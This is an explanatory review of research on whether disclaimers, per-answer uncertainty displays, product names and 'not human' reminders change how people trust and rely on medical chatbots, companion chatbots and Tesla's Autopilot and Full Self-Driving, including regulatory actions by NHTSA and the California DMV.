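In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The replies varied in accuracy, tone and whether they had a disclaimer. Accuracy mattered most, and inaccurate replies scored about two points lower for trust on a seven-point scale. But 11% to 36% of participants thought each inaccurate reply was accurate.

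Between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion on replies with a disclaimer, compared with about 41% to 88% for replies without one. Denecke and Gabarron call the effect of disclaimers mixed and do not treat it as causal, because they did not vary the three features independently, the wording of the disclaimers differed, and everyone saw the replies in the same order.

The mix of replies also limits the study. Only one of the five inaccurate replies had a disclaimer. It advised the user to ignore heartburn because it "is never dangerous", then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, but 77% also recognised the advice as inaccurate. For two inaccurate replies without a disclaimer, the share who would seek a second opinion was almost the same, at 88%. The study therefore can't show whether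 a disclaimer helps people catch bad medical advice, and it measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

| Test of a disclaimer | Stated trust | Reliance on wrong answers | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | Advice rated less helpful but equally accurate, both tasks together | Fell from 56% to 44% (*p* = 0.05) | Improved (*p* = 0.04) |
| Jar estimates | As above | Significant fall only under the strictest definition | No clear change |
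| Medical students | No result reported | No clearly wrong advice to test | Not tested |
| Economics article | No significant change | No significant change | Not tested |
| Health replies | Effect of disclaimer not separated | Mixed, stated intentions only | Not tested |

Only one of these teams tested whether a disclaimer helps people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, and the results differed between its two tasks. The review of organisation-backed advisers similarly finds that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

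### Uncertainty about a particular answer

Unlike a general disclaimer, a display of uncertainty can vary from answer to answer, so it could in principle show users which answers to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three such displays on 192 Americans who had degrees and some experience of language models but didn't work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a prepared AI response to each, and four of the eight responses were correct. Participants could follow links in the responses or search the web before answering.

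One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response. Another saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. A third saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was when generating it, and a control group saw no scores.

The most detailed display, which shaded words, raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% in the control group to 73.0%, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 65.7% and 64.8%. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for correct responses and from 51.7% to 57.3% for incorrect ones, so the gap between the two stayed at 31 points. This is the opposite of general suspicion, which would lower agreement with both.

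The shading may have reassured people about the unshaded words. A model's probability for a word reflects how likely that word was to come next, not how likely the statement is to be true, so a false drug name can have a high probability and get no shading. Villavicencio and colleagues also note that the models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident.

The diagram did not raise agreement, but with it people clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have used its scores in place of outside evidence, although the scores came from the same model as the answer. The single score produced no significant change in agreement or accuracy. Both the diagram and the single score made people less confident in their own answers.

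Expressions of doubt within the answer itself have worked better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. A tentative tone alone may be too subtle, since Denecke and Gabarron's participants often thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it used words such as "probably".

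Sources are another cue about a particular answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment in which sources that users could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Explanations increased reliance on both. Unlike a source, an explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

The review of organisation-backed advisers also describes an experiment in which people learned where an AI system tended to fail and became better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task. An operator could do this after an incident by naming the topics its chatbot gets wrong, as long as it keeps the list up to date. That takes some of the same work as a repair, because somebody has to test the system to find the errors.

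### How often chatbots still give medical disclaimers

Whatever effect disclaimers have on users, one study suggests that AI models have almost stopped giving them in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images to models from several companies, three times each. They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models on the questions, and from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models on the images.

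The decline is probably real, but these figures need some care:

- The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers tested all the models in early 2025, so 26.3% is not a measurement of what users saw in 2022.
- They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a professional or could not give medical advice. A reply that told the user to see a doctor did not count.
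- The image figure for 2025 does not match the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three models gave almost none, but a simple average across the four is still about 10%, not 1%.

Disclaimers were also rare where they might have mattered most. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, compared with 81% of its answers about mental health.

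Later studies with broader definitions found much higher rates. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. In 97% of the 908 replies, the model advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. The advice was stronger for more urgent cases. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but 89% of its replies in this study contained a clear or urgent referral.

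Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten chatbots on lower back pain in November 2025. Of the answers to written questions, 82.8% included a statement that the information was for reference only or that the user should consult a doctor. The rate was 28% for questions with scans, but that figure comes from only five cases, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

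Disclaimer rates can be high even under a narrow definition. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, counted only explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. It found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. For mammograms, Sharma and colleagues had found them in at most 11.7% of responses from any version of GPT-4o they tested. Differences in question wording, image type and model version may all have contributed to the gap.

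On this evidence, by 2025 models seldom said they were not doctors, but they very often told people with symptoms to see one. This is a narrower claim than the headline figures suggest. The newest data are from November 2025 and predate today's leading models.

The decline in disclaimers may have done users little harm. "I am not a doctor" doesn't tell them what to do next, as "see a doctor today" would. None of these studies measured whether people went to a doctor. Sharma and colleagues also found that models that interpreted images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, so some of the missing warnings would have accompanied better answers. Those models still make errors, though, and a user who gets one may see no warning.

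### The best case for disclaimers

Bo and colleagues' LSAT result is the best experimental evidence in favour of disclaimers. One extra sentence helped people reject bad advice, did not appear to make them use good advice less, and took them hardly any more time. People who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice, a difference that did not appear in the other groups. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance from a language model.

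The disclaimer probably worked on the LSAT questions because people could immediately check the AI's reasoning using only what was on the page. By contrast, nobody can count jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar, and Spearing and colleagues' readers would have needed to know some economics. A disclaimer should therefore help most when users can easily check the answer and have some idea how, as when a programmer can run a piece of code. A parent with a feverish child at night often can't easily check the AI's answer.

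Disclaimers also cost almost nothing to add, so even a small benefit could justify one. The experiments were too small to rule out such a benefit. Kiyak and colleagues' results, for example, are compatible with a fairly large effect in either direction. Where errors do enough harm, even general suspicion of AI answers can be worthwhile. A notice can also serve as a stopgap, as CNET's did.

A disclaimer is still not a substitute for fixing the system. On the LSAT questions, where the disclaimer worked best, people followed bad advice 44% of the time when it differed from their own answer. A system that no longer gave the bad advice would have protected all of them, including those who never read the disclaimer. Operators may want a disclaimer for legal reasons, whether or not it changes what users do.

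### Users who have already seen the system fail

After an incident, some users know the system has failed because it failed them or because they read about it. The experiments provide little evidence about these users because none tested a disclaimer added after participants had seen an obvious failure, which is the usual order when an operator relabels a system.

Laboratory studies differ from ordinary use in other ways too. Bo and colleagues had people answer each question before seeing the advice, which itself prompts them to think. Someone who goes straight to a chatbot has no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. Participants also knew they were in an experiment and may have been more careful than usual. The review of organisation-backed advisers found few studies of real customers or citizens using such systems.

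People who have seen AI make errors may already have some of the caution a disclaimer is meant to encourage. Several of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants wrote that they checked the AI's answers because AI had given them wrong information before, and others became suspicious when a link did not work. But Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that past errors can also lead people to ignore good recommendations or stop using a system altogether. For people who have experienced errors, another general warning is either redundant or, if they are already too cautious, harmful. It is more useful to new users who haven't heard about the errors.

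People who know that AI makes mistakes may still miss them. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, a far more thorough warning than a one-line disclaimer. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was error-free. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

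A disclaimer added after a failure could also reassure users, who may take it as a sign that the operator has dealt with the problem, especially if it comes with an announcement about improvements. To test this, researchers could show all participants a chatbot making an obvious mistake, fix the fault for half of them, and show a new notice to half of each group. They would then count how many right and wrong answers each of the four resulting groups accepted. If people who saw the notice but got no fix accepted more wrong answers than people who got neither, the notice would have made the unrepaired system more dangerous.

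## Does a new name or stated role change what people expect and do?

Users are more likely to notice a product's name than a disclaimer. They usually see the name and stated role before the system answers anything, so both can shape what they expect from it. Experiments on chatbots and surveys of drivers suggest that names and roles do shape expectations, but the evidence that they change behaviour is weaker. Most participants in these studies were also forming a first impression, whereas a system renamed after an incident already has users.

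### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three descriptions of language models on 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI. One group watched a video that presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. A second group's video presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and a third's presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

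People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They attributed more thinking to the models (5.00 against 4.47) and more emotion (2.15 against 1.62), but no more bodily sensation. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned.

In this experiment, the grander description changed people's beliefs about what the models could think and feel, but the humbler machine and tool videos made no clear difference. This matters for relabelling because an operator in trouble usually moves to a humbler description, as Catholic Answers did when it turned its AI priest into a lay theologian.

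People who had watched the tool video, however, trusted the models' output more than those who had watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). They were also more confident than people who had watched no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Renaming a "companion" a "tool" might therefore lead users to trust its answers more. Removing the title of priest or doctor could instead reduce trust, because those titles imply authority and "companion" does not.

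Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new people and also measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a prepared response to each from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were correct, and half of both the correct and the incorrect responses contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned.

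The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, but it did not noticeably change how often they followed Theta. People's answers matched Theta's between 74.4% and 76.6% of the time in all four groups. The margin of error was about 5 percentage points either way, so a small effect is possible.

The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% across all groups. This sensitivity would probably help outside the laboratory, where a contradiction is often a sign of an error. It could not help much here, because half of the contradictory responses were right.

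Participants were poor at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, perhaps because they already held mistaken beliefs about some of the questions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the videos affected that gap, so the experiment can't show whether a better description leads to appropriate reliance.

The second experiment also suggests that a label's effect may weaken once people use the system. Some participants rated the models' mental capacities before answering eight questions with Theta, and others did so afterwards. In the companion group, the average rating for thinking was 5.83 among those who had not yet used Theta and 5.41 among those who had. In the tool group, the corresponding ratings were 5.33 and 4.79. This evidence is tentative because there was no significant drop when all the groups that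 had watched a five-minute video were combined.

### Descriptions that people accept and descriptions that they resist

Earlier experiments also kept the system the same and changed only what people were told about it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020) compared metaphors for a conversational agent in a study with 260 people. Crowdworkers had rated possible metaphors for warmth and competence, with a toddler, for instance, rated warm but not competent and a shrewd executive competent but not warm. A hidden human played the agent in every condition, so its ability did not depend on the metaphor.

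People who had used the agent judged it more favourably if the metaphor describing it had suggested low competence. People who had not used it were more interested in trying an agent whose metaphor suggested high competence. This is likely because users compare an agent with what they expected, so one described as an executive is more likely to disappoint them.

If an operator renames a faulty chatbot from "expert adviser" to "trainee helper", satisfaction ratings may rise even though every answer is the same. The operator could then mistake the higher ratings for evidence that the fault is fixed.

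Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Most of them accepted the description, but fewer than half of those warned about manipulation came to see the chatbot that way.

Kloft and colleagues (2024) found even stronger resistance to negative descriptions. They told participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would adapt the screen, and that this would either improve their performance or make it worse, though no AI was actually used. Participants expected to do better with the AI whichever description they had heard, and a second study had the same result.

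People in these experiments seem to have accepted flattering descriptions of AI more readily than unflattering ones. That is a bad sign for relabelling, but the problem may be smaller outside the laboratory. A participant who is given a chatbot and told it is manipulative may reasonably doubt that a university would supply a harmful one. An operator that admits to a fault in its own product may be easier to believe. Khadpe and colleagues also found that a modest metaphor can change how people evaluate an agent, although they did not test whether people accepted its mistakes.

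The only direct replication of this work from 2025 or 2026 appears to be the second experiment by Chen and colleagues. All of this work also leaves out the effect a new role can have on the system's answers. These may change when an operator writes the role into a language model's system prompt, as Diep found with the model given the role of a neurosurgeon.

### What drivers thought "Autopilot" allowed

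Car makers sell similar driver-assistance systems under very different names, so researchers can compare the names of real products. Most of these systems are Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering organisation. At this level, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 driving automation systems. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) explains that the drivers were not told which company used each name or anything else about the systems. Each driver answered questions about two names picked at random, so about 800 drivers were asked about each name.

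| Name | Maker | Thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi and Acura | 21% |

The figure for Super Cruise comes from InsideEVs' *IIHS*, and the one for Traffic Jam Assist comes from Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. The fifth name, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, scored no higher than 33%. With 800 answers per name, Autopilot's lead of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Car Throttle also reports that 34% thought it was safe to talk on a mobile phone while using Autopilot, 16% to text and 8% to watch a film. Six percent thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3% for the other systems.

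The survey also suggests that renaming has limits. If Tesla had used the name Traffic Jam Assist from the start, about one in five drivers might still have thought they could let go of the wheel. A modest name can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise doesn't warn drivers who take their hands off the wheel, because it uses a camera to check that they are looking at the road, so the 27% who thought hands-free driving was safe with it were arguably closer to the truth than the other respondents.

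According to Digital Trends, Tesla said its own research had produced completely different results. Another fair objection is that the people in the survey did not have the manual and on-screen warnings that Tesla owners have. The president of IIHS, David Harkey, accepted that the manual clearly calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but said this message had not reached everybody. He was referring to fatal crashes in which the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

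Two later studies came closer to real use. In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, introduced 90 people to the same driving system under one of two invented names. Some heard about the abilities of "AutonoDrive", and others about the limitations of "DriveAssist". In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name suggested that the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. Because the briefing changed along with the name, the study can't show how much the name contributed to people's wider confidence in the system.

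In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems and found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPilot Assist users. In the 2019 survey, by contrast, Autopilot was well ahead of Super Cruise. The buyers of these cars may differ in other ways, but regular users have also learned how their system behaves, and being able to drive hands-free for miles probably shapes their expectations more than the system's name does.

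### California's case against two names

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016, according to a company filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Both names refer to driver-assistance systems. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023. The DMV objected to the two names and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

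In the filing, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech. At a June 2024 hearing (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024), its lawyers said the names could not mislead anyone because Tesla had repeatedly disclosed that drivers must supervise the car. They added that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. The judge allowed the case to continue.

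By then Tesla had already replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The change came some time after the DMV's accusation, and a federal letter of May 2024 refers to "Supervised". The added word corrects the driver's stated role but contradicts the rest of the name. There appears to be no published test of whether drivers understand the new name better than the old one.

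California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that an administrative law judge found both of the original names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. Tesla could keep its dealer licence if it dealt with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days, and the DMV put the suspension of the manufacturing licence permanently on hold.

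The California DMV confirmed on 17 February, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The agency also treated the earlier addition of "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" as a sufficient correction.

The DMV found fault with the label, so changing the label was an appropriate remedy. The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements, and according to the DMV they still could not in December 2025. Tesla could have made the old name accurate only by building a car that needed no driver. The DMV did not require Tesla to change how the cars drove or how they monitored the people in them.

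Tesla also changed what it sold. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. In February the company replaced the $8,000 one-off price of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription. Electrek points out that this steered customers towards the paid product. The DMV had found both names misleading, and the change also steered customers away from the name Autopilot and towards an amended version of the name Full Self-Driving.

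Tesla is still contesting the decision. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla asked the Superior Court of California to overturn it, days before the DMV announced that the company had complied. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV never proved the names had misled consumers. The IIHS surveys are relevant to that argument but can't settle it, because the 2019 survey left out Tesla's disclosures and the 2022 survey did not isolate the effect of the name. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

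### What the Autopilot recall changed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, examined the driving system as well as its name. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. NHTSA excluded several hundred of them, for example because another driver was at fault or Autopilot had not been on. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

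Many of the drivers had time to react. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which NHTSA had enough data, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

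Those checks had a behaviour fault, because the car accepted inattentive drivers as attentive. NHTSA also criticised Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, for switching off when a driver tried to adjust the steering. This could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Rival systems instead paused and then resumed.

The name "Autopilot" was also a problem. NHTSA wrote that it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", whereas rivals generally used words such as "assist" or "team". In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The crash data can't show how much of that gap came from the name, because every Tesla in the investigation had a system with the same name and the same general approach to monitoring drivers.

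Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 through an over-the-air software update. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla made clear it did not agree with NHTSA's findings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts, none of which changed the Autopilot name.

| Problem | Change in the recall | Type of change |
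|---|---|---|
| Drivers switch off Autosteer by accident and do not notice | Optional setting that also switches off cruise control, so the car slows down | Behaviour, if the driver turns it on |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Driver monitoring |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments | Driver monitoring |
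| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | One-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns | Restriction |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | More prominent warning |

Only the last of these changes resembles relabelling, because it changes how a warning looks. The monitoring changes should work the same way whatever the driver calls the system. For example, a driver who believes Autopilot can handle everything still loses access to it for a week after enough forced shutdowns.

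### Did the recall work?

On 25 April 2024, within five months of the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency had found 20 crashes, nine of them frontal, in cars that already had the update.

Twenty crashes are not enough to show that the recall failed. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes between mid-December and late April is fewer than five a month. This apparently large improvement is uncertain because the second count was preliminary and cars received the update at different times. A proper comparison would need the miles driven each week with and without the remedy, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

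In NHTSA's own test, engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and compared when the warnings began under the old and new software. They found no difference. This result applies only to cars with a covered camera, but it is more direct evidence than the crash count because both versions received the same input.

NHTSA found other weaknesses. The setting for accidental steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it. Phil Koopman, an automated-driving researcher quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, thought Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy".

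By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures how many cars got the update, not how well it worked. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its inquiry.

Adding "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving has not ended the regulator's concerns. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) mentions two other investigations, both into Full Self-Driving. NHTSA opened one in October 2025, covering 2.9 million vehicles, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it moved the other, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that typically comes before a recall.

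The second inquiry concerns glare, airborne dust and other conditions that reduce camera visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving did not detect the reduced visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. A driver who takes the word "Supervised" seriously is more likely to be watching the road, but still has to work out without help that the cameras' view is impaired.

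The other study in the 2019 IIHS report suggests that telling what a system is doing is hard even with a working display. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a system called Drive Pilot. Most untrained volunteers struggled to tell when the lane-centring feature had become inactive. A short introduction to the icons helped many people notice, but they often couldn't explain why the feature had stopped, and a more accurate name would not have given them that information.

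### Renaming a product that people already know

None of these studies renamed a product that people were already used to, so the effects of a rename have to be inferred. The existing evidence suggests that regular users will respond less to the new name than new users will.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose people give a chatbot's name as much weight as ten of its answers. The old name leads them to expect 95% of its answers to be right, and the new one only 60%. For someone who has never used the chatbot, the rename lowers expected accuracy by 35 percentage points. A regular user has already seen 200 answers, of which 190 seemed right. Counting the new name as 6 right answers out of 10 brings that record to 196 out of 210, or 93%, so the regular user's expectation falls by less than 2 points. If nine in ten users are regulars, the average fall is about 5 points.

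A regular user's past experience with a system may be misleading, because an answer that seemed right may have been wrong. Drivers have a similar problem. Someone who has looked away from the road a hundred times without an accident seems to have good evidence that it is safe, and a notice that the driving system has a new name is only weak evidence that it isn't.

Renaming could have more effect than this calculation suggests if people treat it as news. A regular user might wonder why the operator dropped the old name, read about the incident and become much more careful. Publicity would make this more likely. But the operator may prefer not to explain, and a quiet rename can make new users less careful, since someone who has read about the product's failures under its old name may not recognise it under the new one.

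California's remedy governs Tesla's marketing, so it is aimed at people who have yet to buy. Owners have little reason to read advertisements for a car they already have, and many will probably go on calling the system Autopilot. An operator that wants to correct existing users' expectations has to contact them directly and tell them what to do differently, such as to keep watching the road in low sun. Even then, the results from Kloft and colleagues are a reason to check whether the message lowered anyone's expectations.

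Renaming a system after an incident helps most when the old name was at fault and many users are new, and least when the fault is in the product's behaviour and its users are loyal. Father Justin had been online for only about a day, so hardly anyone had a settled habit of treating it as a priest. By contrast, Tesla had used the name Autopilot for more than eleven years before dropping it from its California marketing.

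Researchers could test this directly by letting people use an assistant for several weeks under an ambitious name, then changing the name for half of them and counting how many wrong answers each half accepted. For cars, Tesla may already have useful data. NHTSA asked it for weekly counts of the warnings telling drivers to put their hands on the wheel. If those counts fell among existing owners after a name change, with no change to the software or the warning rules, that would be good evidence that the name affected how people drive. Such a period may be hard to find because Tesla updates its software often.

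## Do reminders that a chatbot is not human, or not a therapist, protect its users?

A more accurate name or warning can help people who misunderstand a system. But users of companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, often know they are talking to software and become attached to it anyway, so a reminder that it isn't human may not correct any false belief. New York and California passed laws in 2025 requiring such reminders, after news reports and lawsuits linked chatbots to several suicides.

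### What the two laws require

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) applies to systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts customer service bots and tools sold mainly for research or efficiency. California's law, SB 243, is narrower for adults and more detailed for children, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

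| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to adults | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human |
| Notice to children | The same as for adults | If the operator knows the user is a minor, a disclosure that it is AI, and a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
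| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect such messages and refer the user to a crisis service | Procedures to prevent harmful content and refer users to helplines |
| Other duties | None in this law | Measures against sexual content for known minors, and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit minors |

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California operators must put their crisis procedures on their websites, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. An earlier version of SB 243, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required reminders every three hours for all users. It would also have made operators take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable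 intervals, which can keep people coming back. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed further bills in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions.

A three-hour interval between reminders mostly affects people who chat for very long stretches. Someone who uses a companion app for 20 minutes ten times a day exceeds three hours in total, but New York would probably require only one notice. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues used chat histories that 130 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. Half of these users had 47 messages or fewer in total. At the average message length, that is under 2,000 words, which few people would need three hours to exchange. Some of the histories may be incomplete, however.

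### The argument against mandatory reminders

In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. Theirs is an opinion paper, based on earlier research rather than a trial of reminders. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises their argument in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

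One argument against reminders is that users already know the chatbot is not human. In an interview with Kokal (2026), *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius said that people in their own study of Replika had formed long friendships and romances with the chatbot, "fully aware of its status". In a later experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people discussed a policy with a chatbot that had no AI label, and 98% of them knew afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot. Almost 30% of them also wrongly remembered seeing a label. However, it is easier to know this after a short chat about policy than during months with a companion that has a name, a face and a memory.

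Critics of these reminders also argue that knowing a chatbot is not human does not prevent attachment to it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots and found that awareness of the AI's nature did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes one user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion, knew that it was not human, and still grieved when an update made it colder. Such posts show that this knowledge sometimes fails to protect people, but not how often it succeeds, because someone who remembered that the chatbot was only software and lost interest has little reason to write about it.

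Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that a reminder could strengthen attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and, they believe, won't judge or tease them. Confiding tends to increase feelings of closeness, and Campos-Castillo says in Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, that decades of research support this. But nobody appears to have tested whether a reminder makes people confide more.

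The fourth premise is that reminders can hurt users. Some users feel supported by a companion but sad that it is artificial, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal when their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. This is serious evidence about sudden changes in a chatbot's behaviour, but weaker evidence about on-screen notices, which don't change how the companion behaves.

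They worry most that an isolated person might take the reminder to mean that the companion exists somewhere else, and try to join it by dying. The evidence is a final message from one young person who died by suicide, and notebooks in which two teenagers repeatedly wrote "I will shift", a phrase from an online community interested in moving to other realities. This doesn't show that a reminder contributed to a death, and Campos-Castillo acknowledges that outside stress and mental illness may have driven both the chatbot use and the wish to shift.

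These premises are in some tension. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new information, and it is not obvious why it would make them confide more or feel worse. The argument works only if a reminder can bring a known fact to mind when the user isn't thinking about it, which is the same effect that supporters of reminders rely on.

### The reply from supporters

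When the law passed, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accepted that people know a companion is AI. But he argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that they begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before attachment develops. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in such reminders.

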